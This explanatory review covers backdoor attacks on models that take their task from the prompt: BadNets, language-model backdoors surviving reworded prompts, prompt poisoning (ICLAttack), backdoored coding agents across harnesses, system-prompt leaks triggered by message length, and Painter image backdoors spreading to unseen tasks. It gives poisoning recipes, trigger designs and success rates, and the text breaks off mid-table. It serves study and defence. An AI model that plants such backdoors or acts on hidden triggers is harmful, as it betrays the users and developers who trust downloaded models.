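# Backdoors that reach tasks absent from training in models that learn from context, and what they mean for trust in downloaded models

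## What is a backdoor in a model that takes its task from the prompt?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that someone adds during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, an instruction or a small patch on an image. The model works as its users expect unless the trigger is present, in which case it gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns the unwanted behaviour along with the wanted one.

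Early research on backdoors dealt with models that do one job, such as reading road signs. Many current models attempt whatever task the user sets in the prompt, either with an instruction or with a few examples. A trigger that an attacker plants using one task might therefore also work on tasks the attacker didn't use.

### The classic case

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers used a network that finds road signs in photographs and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They copied some of the training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and changed the label to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the original photographs and the altered copies together. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the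 yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Such a backdoor is hard to catch because the gap between 89.3% and 90.0% is small, and the examples a careful buyer sets aside for testing contain no yellow squares. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner, and the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network without the backdoor.

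Let *g*(*x*, *t*) be the input *x* with the trigger *t* added, and let *y*\* be the output the attacker wants. The model learns the backdoor through ordinary training on a mix of clean pairs (*x*, *y*) and poisoned pairs (*g*(*x*, *t*), *y*\*). *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a paper about removing backdoors from language models, still uses this construction, with text responses in place of labels.

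The road-sign example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model does a single task, so the attacker knows every possible answer and can pick a wrong one. The second is that the model always takes a picture as input and returns a label.

Gu and colleagues loosened the first assumption slightly by imagining a user who downloads the backdoored American sign reader and retrains its last layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs, which fall into five categories instead of three. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A Swedish network built from an American one without the backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. Part of the backdoor's effect therefore survived a change of task, but the user had to retrain the network to make that change, and the new network still performed only one task.

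### When the prompt sets the task

In-context learning lets a model take on a new task without retraining, so its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, describes it as specifying a task through the text that the model receives. The user supplies an instruction, some worked examples or both, and the model continues the text. Brown and colleagues called the method "few-shot" when the prompt holds several examples (typically 10 to 100 in their tests), "one-shot" when it holds one, and "zero-shot" when it holds only an instruction.

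A prompt for judging the sentiment of film reviews can be as short as three lines:

> Review: The plot dragged for two hours. Sentiment: negative
> Review: I would happily watch it again. Sentiment: positive
> Review: The lead actor was superb. Sentiment:

A capable model continues with "positive". If the user replaces the sentiment labels with French translations of the reviews, the model will translate the last line using the same weights.

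Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* that both of the old assumptions now fail. The attacker gives up control of the weights before any user writes a prompt. The user may want translation when the attacker planted a backdoor for sentiment classification. Even a user who wants sentiment classification chooses the examples, the label words ("positive" and "negative", "good" and "bad", "5" and "0") and the layout that joins each text to its label, and the attacker cannot list all the combinations. Kandpal and colleagues therefore required a successful backdoor to work for every reasonable prompt for the chosen task, meaning any prompt with which the model achieves non-trivial accuracy. They also required that the backdoor not make the model worse at other tasks.

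The same arrangement works with images. *Images Speak in Images* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Painter, a model whose prompt is a pair of pictures. The user fills three panels of a two-by-two grid with an example input, the matching output and a new input, and the model paints the fourth. If the example pair shows a noisy photograph and a clean version of it, the model removes noise from the new photograph. If the pair shows a room and a greyscale map of distances, the model estimates distances.

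Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024), in *Context is the Key*, planted backdoors in a model of this design. They reasoned that an attacker would have no control over a user's example pair, so they put the trigger, a green square, only on the new input. They trained the model to output an entirely green picture when the trigger was present. Because the output is a picture and not a class label, the attack's success can't be measured by how often a label flips.

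For both text and image models, the basic threat is that an attacker alters a pretrained model with a short round of further training and publishes the result, which a stranger then downloads. Gu and colleagues described such a download from an online repository in 2017. Abad and colleagues name GitHub and Hugging Face, two popular sites for sharing code and models, as places where the altered copy could appear. The attacker needs relatively little money, because briefly retraining an existing model costs much less than training a large one from scratch.

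After the download, the trigger still has to reach the model. Suppose a shop uses the model to sort customer reviews. Anyone who knows the trigger word can type it into a review. The shop's staff do not know the word, so they will see nothing wrong in their tests.

### How far a trigger can carry

In the least demanding kind of transfer, a backdoor still works when the poisoned task is given in a new prompt. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, poisoned a model with film reviews followed by the word "Sentiment" and a label. They then asked the model for the same judgement in other words, such as whether the speaker would recommend the film, with "yes" and "no" as the answers. The backdoor has carried over if the trigger still produces the unfavourable answer.

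A backdoor must generalise further to affect a trained but unpoisoned task, which the model has learned only from clean examples. Painter's training included both semantic segmentation, in which the model colours each pixel according to the kind of thing it shows, and distance estimation. An attacker might poison only segmentation, and a user might then ask for distances in a photograph with the green square on it. No training example paired the square with a spoiled distance map.

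An unseen task has no examples, clean or poisoned, in the training that the study controls. Abad and colleagues call such tasks out-of-domain. They use single object segmentation, in which the model picks out one object using an example of the same kind, to test whether the trigger also works on a task that the model has to work out from the prompt.

Whether an attacker wants a backdoor to spread to other tasks depends on the attacker's aim. A task-specific backdoor should fire only when the user prompts the model for one chosen task, so a trigger that also works on other tasks is a defect that may give the attack away. A task-agnostic backdoor should fire on any task whenever the trigger is present, so the same measured spread can count as a success, though it harms the person who downloaded the model in both cases.

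Whether a task counts as "unseen" depends on how much it must differ from the training tasks to count as a new one. Painter's training included no dataset for single object segmentation, but it did include extensive practice at two other kinds of segmentation. Wang and colleagues' own out-of-domain demonstrations were also similar to the training tasks. In them, Painter segmented objects and marked keypoints (such as the joints of a body) for kinds of object outside its training categories. A trigger that works on such a task has generalised much less than one that works on, say, the colouring of black-and-white photographs.

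Research on text models has a stricter convention for what counts as an unseen task. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which studied training on many tasks phrased as instructions, grouped 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and held out a task's whole cluster when testing it as unseen. If only single datasets were held out, a model could train on one collection of film reviews and be tested on another as a supposedly new task. Even the strict rule covers only the training that the researchers run themselves. A language model has usually been trained on a lot of web text beforehand, some of which may contain the held-out task in another form. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it has already seen in training.

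### Measuring the damage

When the output is a label or a fixed phrase, the main measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. For example, if the attacker's target is "negative" and the model gives that label to 180 of 200 positive reviews containing the trigger, the attack success rate is 90%. Kandpal and colleagues leave out inputs whose correct answer is already the attacker's target, because otherwise a perfectly accurate model without a backdoor would score 50% on a test set where half the reviews are negative. The rate also needs to be compared with the clean model's. If the clean model labels 20 of the same 200 triggered reviews negative, 10 of the 90 percentage points would have been there without any attack.

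Clean performance is how well the backdoored model does on inputs without the trigger. The backdoored road-sign reader scored 89.3%, 0.7 points below the honest network's 90.0%. But an average can hide larger changes on particular kinds of input. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. A model with many tasks has a clean performance score for each, and a user who checks one learns little about the others.

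A picture can be more or less spoiled, so Abad and colleagues replaced the attack success rate with degradation, the loss in a task's score relative to the original clean model:

degradation = (loss in score ÷ score of the clean model on clean inputs) × 100%

The segmentation score measures the overlap between the regions the model marks and the true ones, with 1 as the maximum. The clean model scored 0.49, and one backdoored model scored 0.05 on triggered images. Dividing the loss of 0.44 by 0.49 gives a degradation of 89.8%. Degradation on this task cannot exceed 100%, because the score cannot fall below zero. The error of a distance estimate has no upper limit, and when it rose from 0.28 to 1.10 in the same model, the degradation was 293%. The two percentages are on different scales, so the second result is not necessarily three times as bad as the first.

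The formula also combines several kinds of harm. On images without a trigger, the same model's distance error rose from 0.28 to 0.32, a 14% degradation that comes from the retraining alone. The patch itself may also do harm by covering part of the picture. In one of the *BadNets* experiments, the accuracy of a network without a backdoor dropped from 90.0% to 82.0% when the researchers added the yellow square to the signs. Separating this effect from the backdoor's requires a comparison with the clean model on the same triggered images, which the formula does not include.

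How much degradation counts as a successful attack is partly a matter of choice. Abad and colleagues suggest 30%. They blended photographs with increasing amounts of plain green and fed them to an image classifier, whose accuracy fell from 72.63% to about 50% at the point where a standard measure of image similarity had dropped by 30%. This is a reasonable basis for the threshold in tasks that restore photographs, but a weaker one for distance errors, where a 30% change means something different.

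### Poisoned weights and poisoned prompts

*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) also describes backdoor attacks for in-context learning, but of a different kind. Its method, ICLAttack, poisons the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In one version, the attacker inserts a harmless-looking sentence, "I watched this 3D movie", into some of the negative reviews that serve as examples, and leaves their labels correct. The model learns from the prompt to associate the sentence with "negative", so it tends to answer "negative" even when a user submits a favourable review that contains it. In another version, the trigger is the layout around the examples, and the user's text needs no alteration.

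In tests by Zhao and colleagues, these attacks had an average success rate of 95.0% over three datasets on OPT, a family of open language models. However, the attacker must control the prompt. Zhao and colleagues assume a service in which the attacker writes the examples and users only send queries. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds shared prompt templates and agent systems as settings where users may not control the examples. It also notes that the method requires no access to training data or weights, so it works on models such as GPT-4 that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface.

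Ren and colleagues explain the effect by supposing that the model draws two readings from a poisoned prompt, the real task and the attack. Let *r* be the weight that the examples give to the task divided by the weight they give to the attack. Under their assumptions, the probability that the attack succeeds is at most

1 ÷ (*r* + 1)

so the ceiling is 50% when the two readings weigh the same and 20% when the task weighs four times as much. Each clean example in the prompt pushes *r* up. Their defence accordingly adds clean examples, half of them chosen for their resemblance to the suspect ones and half because the model answers them correctly with high confidence. It outperformed earlier defences by 26.02% on average. The derivation treats the weights of the two readings as independent, which is a strong assumption, since more weight on one would ordinarily mean less on the other. The direction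 of the effect is plausible all the same.

ICLAttack poisons the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, so a user can remove the attack by discarding that prompt and writing a new one. A new prompt doesn't remove a backdoor in a downloaded model's weights, because the model uses those weights to process every prompt.

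## Does a backdoor survive when the same task is prompted differently?

An attacker who poisons a model for sentiment classification must choose a wording for the poisoned examples, and most users will word their prompts differently. Kandpal and colleagues presented a study of this problem at a 2023 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They describe it as the first study of backdoors in language models that users adapt by prompting rather than by further training.

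### Three conditions for a successful attack

Kandpal and colleagues divide a prompt into a layout, a set of label words and some worked examples. Let *q* be a user's choice of all three. Let *F* be the original model and *F*′ the backdoored one. Then *F*(*x*; *q*) is the label *F* gives to input *x* under prompt *q*. As before, *g*(*x*, *t*) is the input with the trigger added and *y*\* is the attacker's label.

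The attack succeeds if the backdoored model gives the attacker's label to triggered inputs from the chosen task:

P[*F*′(*g*(*x*, *t*); *q*) = *y*\*] ≈ 1

It must also keep its accuracy on clean inputs from that task, which means being right at least as often as the original model:

P[*F*′(*x*; *q*) = *y*] ≥ P[*F*(*x*; *q*) = *y*]

Finally, it must do no worse than the original on other tasks. Here *S* is a score that suits the task, such as accuracy for classification or BLEU for translation (a measure, from 0 to 100, of how much the output overlaps with a human translation), and E is the average over examples of the other task:

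E[*S*(*F*′(*x*; *q*), *y*)] ≥ E[*S*(*F*(*x*; *q*), *y*)]

Each condition must hold for every reasonable *q*, so the attacker can ignore a prompt only if the model cannot do the task with it anyway. Such prompts are common. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested 21 models on four classification datasets and found that a poor layout could reduce even the strongest models to random guessing. Kandpal and colleagues require "non-trivial" accuracy but set no threshold, which makes one of their results hard to judge.

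### Training the backdoor

The researchers planted the backdoor by training pretrained models a little further on a mix of clean and triggered examples of the target task. All the examples used the same layout and the same set of label words. For film reviews, the layout was the word "Review", the text, the word "Sentiment" and then "Negative" or "Positive". The trigger was a single token (a word or part of a word) chosen at random from the model's vocabulary and inserted at a random place in the text.

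The clean examples help preserve accuracy, but they may also help plant the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples can fail to teach a backdoor by themselves but teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. A poisoned example alone doesn't show which of its features caused the odd output. Clean examples that share the other features but have normal outputs single out the trigger.

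Kandpal and colleagues trained the model to minimise

loss = −E[log *f*′(*y* | *x*; *p*, *l*)] + λ‖θ′ − θ‖

The first term is the cross-entropy, where *f*′ is the probability that the model gives to the label in the training set, under the single layout *p* and label words *l* used for poisoning. An example adds about 0.1 to the loss if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. The second term penalizes the distance between the new weights θ′ and the original weights θ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

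The penalty made the backdoor carry over better to new prompts. Kandpal and colleagues planted the sentiment backdoor in three ways: with cross-entropy alone, with cross-entropy plus the penalty, and with the ordinary language-modelling loss, which trains the model to predict all of the text, not only the label. All three methods taught the model to link the trigger to the attacker's label in the prompt layout used for poisoning. Without the penalty, that link often weakened or disappeared under other layouts.

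They did not test why, but earlier work on fine-tuning suggests a reason. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) describes fine-tuning mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. As its accuracy on that task rose, its ability to answer trivia questions after seeing one worked example dropped sharply, and it started answering them with "True" or "False". The model became tied to the training format at the very start of fine-tuning. A model that specialises in this way could learn to answer "Negative" when the trigger and the word "Sentiment" appear together, which does not help the attacker when a prompt asks for a star rating. If the weights stay near their original values, the model can still recognise a request for sentiment in many wordings, and the trigger may become linked to the task instead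 of the layout. This explanation fits the comparison of the three methods, though neither study tested it directly.

### Results under new prompts

The main experiments used three early open language models: GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J with 6 billion. The four target tasks were judging film reviews (SST2), sorting news by topic (AG News), sorting questions by the type of answer they need (TREC) and sorting encyclopedia entries by subject (DBPedia). Each test prompt contained four worked examples and used a layout or label words absent from the poisoned data. The researchers adjusted the models' outputs with a standard correction, based on the answer each model gives to an empty input such as "N/A". This reduces the differences between prompts, so users who skip it may see more variation.

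The table shows the attack success rate under new prompts, with the clean model's rate in brackets. The clean rates are worked out from the differences that Kandpal and colleagues report.

| Poisoned task | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 48% (31%) | 99% (4%) | 100% (3%) |
| News topics, 4 labels | 62% (34%) | 90% (40%) | 59% (10%) |
| Question types, 6 labels | 59% (1%) | 37% (0%) | 100% (2%) |
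| Encyclopedia subjects, 14 labels | 2% (1%) | 9% (1%) | 81% (3%) |

For film reviews and encyclopedia entries, the backdoor became more effective with each increase in model size. For question types, it weakened at 2.7 billion parameters before reaching 100% at 6 billion, and for news topics, its success rate was lowest in the largest model. Some of the high rates also include many mistakes that the clean model makes too. The 90% rate for news topics is only 50 points above the rate without a backdoor.

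The trigger's two low success rates on encyclopedia entries are not equally informative. Under the new prompt, the smallest model labelled only 15% of clean entries correctly, compared with 39% for the original model and about 7% expected from guessing among fourteen labels. With accuracy that low, the prompt may not count as reasonable, so the trigger's 2% success rate shows little about whether the backdoor carried over. The 2.7-billion-parameter model labelled 87% of clean entries correctly, but the trigger worked on only 9% of inputs, so the backdoor failed even though the model could do the task with the new prompt.

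The most thorough test of prompt wording used only film reviews. Kandpal and colleagues wrote twelve new prompts, some very different from the original. One asked for a rating of 0 or 5 stars. Another placed the text in a sentence about a Roger Ebert review and had the model complete a remark on the film's reception with "bad" or "good". The attack's success rate on the 6-billion-parameter model was above 90% with all twelve prompts, while rates on the smaller models varied more. The researchers concluded that backdoors in larger models are more robust to changes in the prompt.

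That conclusion depends on one task and three models. Each of the other tasks was tested with only one new prompt, and some of those prompts differed more from the poisoned wording than others. The new prompt for question types kept the same label words but in lower case, while the one for news replaced "World" and "Sports" with "international" and "athletics". The gap between the largest model's 100% on questions and 59% on news may partly reflect this difference in wording.

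On clean inputs, nine of the twelve backdoored models were more accurate at the target task than the originals, because the poisoned training set also contained clean examples of that task. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy at classifying question types rose from 18% to 71%. A user who compared the original and backdoored versions on that task would prefer the backdoored one.

### Choosing a prompt for its accuracy

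People who build on language models usually try several prompts and keep the most accurate one. Kandpal and colleagues found that this helps the attacker, because among the prompts they tested, those with higher clean accuracy also tended to have higher attack success rates. Each model's most accurate prompt had an attack success rate close to the highest for that model.

A likely reason is that both results depend on whether the model recognises the task. If unclear wording keeps the model from treating the prompt as a request for sentiment, it will often misclassify clean reviews, and a trigger tied to sentiment classification will have little effect. A clearer prompt raises both accuracy and the attack success rate. The two do not always go together, since the 2.7-billion-parameter model had high accuracy on encyclopedia entries but a low attack success rate.

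Users who download a new model may need to search again for a good prompt, because Voronov and colleagues found that the best prompt layout for one model often does not suit another, even in the same family. A search that looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find a prompt that avoids the backdoor. Searching for a prompt that resists the trigger may not help much either. Abad and colleagues tried 485 example pairs on a backdoored image model and concluded that some could slightly improve its robustness.

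### Tests on newer models

Later researchers have repeated the wording test in several settings, often using a language model to do the rewriting. *BadToken* (2025) studies models that take images and text. It used GPT-4o to turn an instruction to describe an image into three others, one of which asked for an emotionally resonant caption, and reports a high attack success rate with all three. *BEAT* (2025) studies agents that act on what they see, where the trigger is an object such as a vase. It tested a backdoored Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with a reworded system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request). The attack success rate was 65.9%, which the paper describes as slightly lower than with the original wording. The researchers had asked for a rewrite that kept the meaning and all the important details, so this was a milder change than switching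 from "Negative" to "0 stars".

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) gives a clearer sign that a model can learn a general rule. Its trigger is the length of the user's message, and the triggered model reveals its system prompt, which may be private. The poisoned examples contained ten common system prompts. When the model ran with a new one, a long enough message made it reveal the new prompt rather than one of the ten from training.

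For models that write and run code, much of the prompt comes from software called a harness, which supplies the system prompt, lists the available tools and carries out the model's commands. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, poisoned two Qwen3.5 models with examples from one harness, Claude Code, and then ran them in two others without further training:

| Attack success rate in | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
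|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (source of the poisoned examples) | 97% | 91% |
| Pi | 74% | 77% |
| Codex CLI | 37% | 63% |

The researchers think Codex CLI gave the lowest rates because it requires commands in a different form, whereas Pi's command tool resembles Claude Code's. If they are right, changing the form of the *output* matters a good deal, much as changing the label words might in a classification prompt.

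The same study shows that an attacker can prevent the backdoor from carrying over to other harnesses. In one version, the researchers trained the models to react to the trigger only if the harness also offered a tool specific to Claude Code. With the tool present, the attack success rate was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger, but it fell to zero when they removed the tool or used Pi. A user who tested such a model in another harness would see no sign of the backdoor, even with the trigger in the input.

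A backdoor can also work when the poisoned text looks quite unlike the prompts the model later receives. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained from scratch on web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned, and then turned into agents using clean data. None of the poisoned documents used the agent's chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. Some showed conversations in other templates, while others described the trigger and the resulting command in ordinary prose. In the 4-billion-parameter model, with file paths containing a company's name as the trigger, the attack success rate was 92.7% with the prose documents and 3.2% with the conversations. A prompt counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, a more generous measure than a single attempt. The researchers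 suggest that the prose taught the model something it treats as a fact and can use in any format, while the conversations taught a pattern of reply that later training easily overwrites.

### Does the effect of model size hold up?

Hu and colleagues also found that the backdoor carried over better in larger models. With the prose documents and the same trigger, the attack success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The results from Syros and colleagues are more mixed. Their larger model had a lower attack success rate in the original harness but kept more of it in Codex CLI. When they used the same harness with unfamiliar code repositories, the larger model had no consistent advantage.

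Other studies compare model sizes without changing the prompt, so they show how easily models learn a backdoor but not whether it survives rewording. Their results also conflict. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that average attack success in Qwen2.5-Coder models rose from 78.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% at 14 billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent trend with size in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that causes wrong labels succeeded almost every time at 1 and 4 billion parameters but only 2 to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. Another, which changes the sentiment of the output, failed completely at 7 and 70 billion.

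Larger size therefore seems to help a backdoor survive a new prompt in some model families, but the models tested had at most 9 billion parameters. This evidence is not enough to predict a backdoor's robustness from model size alone.

### Performance on other tasks

To check their third condition, Kandpal and colleagues tested each backdoored model on the three classification tasks they had not poisoned and on German-to-English translation. Translation worsened most in the 6-billion-parameter model with the film-review backdoor, where the BLEU score fell by 16.75 points, from about 28.5 to 11.8. A model of the same size with the encyclopedia backdoor fell from 92% to 60% accuracy on film reviews, where guessing would give about 50%.

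Many of the other losses were small, and most models kept at least 75% of the original's performance. But all twelve did worse than the original on at least one other task, so none strictly met the third condition. Eleven did worse at translation. For each of the four poisoned tasks, the 6-billion-parameter model lost more performance in translation than the other sizes did. A user who tested translation would therefore have been most likely to notice a problem at this size, which also had the most robust film-review backdoor.

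All of these scores come from inputs without the trigger. Kandpal and colleagues wanted a task-specific backdoor, but their third condition uses only the plain input *x*, not the triggered input *g*(*x*, *t*). A backdoor that fired on every task would therefore meet all three conditions as well as one that fired only on film reviews.

Testing for this would also require a new measure of success, because "negative" is not a possible answer when the prompt asks for a news topic. Researchers would have to look for that word in free text or measure how far the trigger lowers the score. They would also need the clean model's scores on the same triggered inputs, since a stray word can spoil a translation even without a backdoor. The 2023 experiments do not show whether the film-review trigger had any effect on translation or news topics.

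## Can a backdoor reach an image task the model was never trained on?

Abad and colleagues tested their trigger on tasks they had not poisoned, including single object segmentation, which Painter was never trained on. They report scores for 13 backdoored models. In four of them, the trigger reduced the score on this unseen task almost to zero. All four had learned from poisoned examples of semantic segmentation, a closely related task. In the other nine, the trigger had little or no effect on the score.

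### How Painter takes its task from a picture

Painter can do many tasks with one set of weights because Wang and colleagues turned every task into filling in a missing picture. This required each task's answers to be colour images. For distance estimation, they mapped 0 to 10 metres onto grey levels from 0 to 255, so a wall 5 metres away has the value 127. For semantic segmentation with 150 categories, they wrote each category's number in base 6 and used its three digits to set the red, green and blue channels. Tasks such as deraining, which removes rain from a photograph, needed no conversion because their answers are already photographs.

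During training, the model received two examples of the same task in one grid, with the inputs on one side and the outputs on the other. Wang and colleagues hid blocks covering about 75% of the output side and trained the model to reconstruct the hidden pixels. When someone uses the model, the whole panel for the new output is blank, and only the user's example pair identifies the task.

Painter's design suits an attacker who wants a backdoor to spread to other tasks, because an all-green picture has the right format for every task the model can do.

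### Planting the backdoor

Abad and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the model's weights and training data. They took the trained Painter model, which has 371 million parameters, and chose a task to poison. In a quarter of that task's examples, they added the green square to the top left corner of the new input, covering 10% of it, and replaced the correct output with the all-green picture. They retrained the model on this mix of clean and poisoned examples for 5 to 10 passes through the data, stopping early if the loss on triggered test examples fell below 0.1.

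They made three models, each with one poisoned task: semantic segmentation (5,000 poisoned examples), deraining (3,250) or low-light enhancement (121), which brightens dark photographs. Poisoning less than a quarter of the examples did not change the model's behaviour much.

The researchers tested every model on six tasks, with and without the green square. For both kinds of segmentation, the score is the overlap with the true regions. For the three tasks that restore photographs, one of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

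PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(*M*² ÷ mean squared error)

Here *M* is the largest value a pixel can have. A higher PSNR is better, and a drop of 10 means the squared error is ten times as large. For distance estimation, the relative error is the average error as a fraction of the true distance, so lower is better.

### Results with one poisoned task

In each cell of the table, the first number is the backdoored model's score on clean inputs and the second is its score with the trigger.

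| Task tested | Original model, clean | Segmentation poisoned | Low-light poisoned | Deraining poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation (overlap) | 0.49 | 0.48 → 0.05 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.49 → 0.48 |
| Low-light enhancement (PSNR) | 22.26 | 21.63 → 14.95 | 22.00 → 12.84 | 22.26 → 18.19 |
| Deraining (PSNR) | 27.01 | 26.10 → 20.54 | 25.67 → 21.72 | 25.67 → 11.90 |
| Denoising (PSNR) | 22.89 | 21.01 → 13.19 | 21.92 → 16.19 | 21.67 → 15.05 |
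| Distance estimation (relative error) | 0.08 | 0.09 → 0.43 | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.10 → 0.10 |
| Single object segmentation (overlap), unseen | 0.73 | 0.61 → 0.02 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.76 |

The trigger badly damaged the poisoned task in all three models, but its effect on other tasks depended on which task was poisoned. When segmentation was poisoned, the score on the unseen task fell from the original 0.73 to 0.02, a 97% degradation, compared with 90% on segmentation itself. Distance estimation also suffered badly. When low-light enhancement or deraining was poisoned, the green square did not make the model worse at the unseen task.

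The segmentation backdoor is clearly not task-specific, although Abad and colleagues intended all three backdoors to be. They acknowledge this "residual" effect on other tasks and advise an attacker to balance the backdoor's strength against its spread.

They also understate the harm to clean performance. They put the largest loss at 4.96%, on deraining, and say the effect on additional tasks is smaller still. But their results include a 16% loss on single object segmentation in the segmentation-poisoned model, and distance errors that rose by 12 to 25% in the three models, all without a trigger.

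### Results with two poisoned tasks

To make a task-agnostic backdoor, the researchers trained the model on one poisoned task and then on a second. They expected that a model that learned to produce the same green picture in two tasks would treat the backdoor as a separate task and apply it more widely. Three tasks give six ordered pairs. The table again shows clean scores first, then triggered scores.

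| Poisoned first, then second | Semantic segmentation (overlap) | Distance estimation (relative error) | Single object segmentation (overlap), unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, low-light | 0.48 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.72 | 0.57 → 0.00 |
| Segmentation, deraining | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.09 → 1.17 | 0.63 → 0.00 |
| Low-light, segmentation | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.17 → 1.14 | 0.64 → 0.00 |
| Low-light, deraining | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.13 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
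| Deraining, low-light | 0.49 → 0.47 | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| Deraining, segmentation | 0.49 → 0.22 | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.80 → 0.76 |

The trigger destroyed performance on the unseen task in three of the six models and barely changed it in the other three. In the model in the last row, the trigger more than halved the score on semantic segmentation but took only 0.04 off the score on single object segmentation. This contradicts Abad and colleagues' claim that the backdoor generalises to every task whenever segmentation is one of the two.

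The researchers suggest that the order explains the exception, and that an attacker should start with the larger and more complex task. The two models that combine segmentation with deraining fit this advice, since the trigger reached the unseen task only when segmentation came first. With segmentation and low-light enhancement, the trigger reached it in either order, but putting segmentation second greatly reduced clean performance. PSNR on clean deraining fell from 27.01 to 15.72, and clean segmentation fell from 0.49 to 0.37, so a user who ran ordinary tests would probably reject the model. The paper gives one score per ordering and reports no repeated runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

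Poisoning deraining and low-light enhancement at the same time instead of in sequence made little difference. The score on the unseen task was 0.76 without the trigger and 0.75 with it.

A task-agnostic backdoor should affect all six tasks and leave clean performance intact. By the researchers' suggested threshold of 30% degradation, only two of the six models have a backdoor that affects all six tasks. One is the model whose clean deraining and segmentation had deteriorated badly. The other, with segmentation poisoned first and deraining second, kept most of its clean performance and is the study's best example of a backdoor that works on every task tested.

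Retraining had made even that model worse at the unseen task when no trigger was present, lowering its score from 0.73 to 0.63. Every model in which the trigger reached this task scored 12 to 22% below the original on clean inputs, while the other models with one or two poisoned tasks scored between 0.72 and 0.80. A user who had the original Painter could have noticed the drop, but only by testing this particular task.

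### Where "13 times" and "0.06%" come from

The abstract of the paper reports a maximum of "13× degradation" directly after describing attacks on unseen tasks. The number comes from distance estimation. The original model's relative error on clean photographs was 0.08, and the model with segmentation and then deraining poisoned had an error of 1.17 on triggered ones:

(1.17 − 0.08) ÷ 0.08 × 100% = 1,362.5%

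The error in distance estimation rose by 13.6 times its original value, but Painter had been trained on this task, with about 24,000 clean examples and no poisoned ones. The overlap score for the unseen task could not produce such a figure.

The "13 times" figure also depends heavily on the choice of measure. Abad and colleagues scored the same distance estimates in two other ways. The root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, rose from 0.28 to 2.40 metres, a degradation of 757%. The share of pixels with an estimate reasonably close to the true distance fell from 95% to 15%, a degradation of 84%. The model's distance estimates have become useless by all three measures.

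The paper also claims that poisoning 0.06% of the data is enough. That figure is the 121 poisoned low-light photographs divided by the 191,517 examples in Painter's original training. But the attacker retrained the model on only the low-light set, which has 485 photographs, so a quarter of the data that planted the backdoor was poisoned. The higher proportion is no obstacle for an attacker who does the retraining, because they can poison as much of the data as they like. However, the experiment didn't test whether someone could plant the backdoor by slipping 121 altered pictures into a developer's much larger training set.

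The model with the 13-fold error had 8,250 poisoned examples in its training data, equal to 4.3% of the size of the original training set. The introduction mentions this error in the same sentence as the claim about 121 examples, which wrongly suggests that 121 could produce it. The model with 121 poisoned examples had a relative distance error of 0.09 with or without the trigger. Its score on the unseen task was also the same in both conditions, at 0.76, although the paper lists unseen tasks among those that 121 malicious examples can affect.

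### Poisoning a task that is new to the model

Abad and colleagues also poisoned a task that Painter had not learned, colouring black-and-white photographs, to test their idea that planting a backdoor amounts to teaching the model an additional task. They made pairs of colour and black-and-white images from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and trained three models, varying how many pairs they used and how many they poisoned.

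| Training data for colorization | Low-light enhancement (PSNR) | Distance estimation (relative error) | Single object segmentation (overlap), unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the collection, a quarter poisoned | 19.41 → 14.05 | 0.15 → 0.17 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| 10% of the collection, a quarter poisoned | 20.01 → 15.82 | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.82 → 0.75 |
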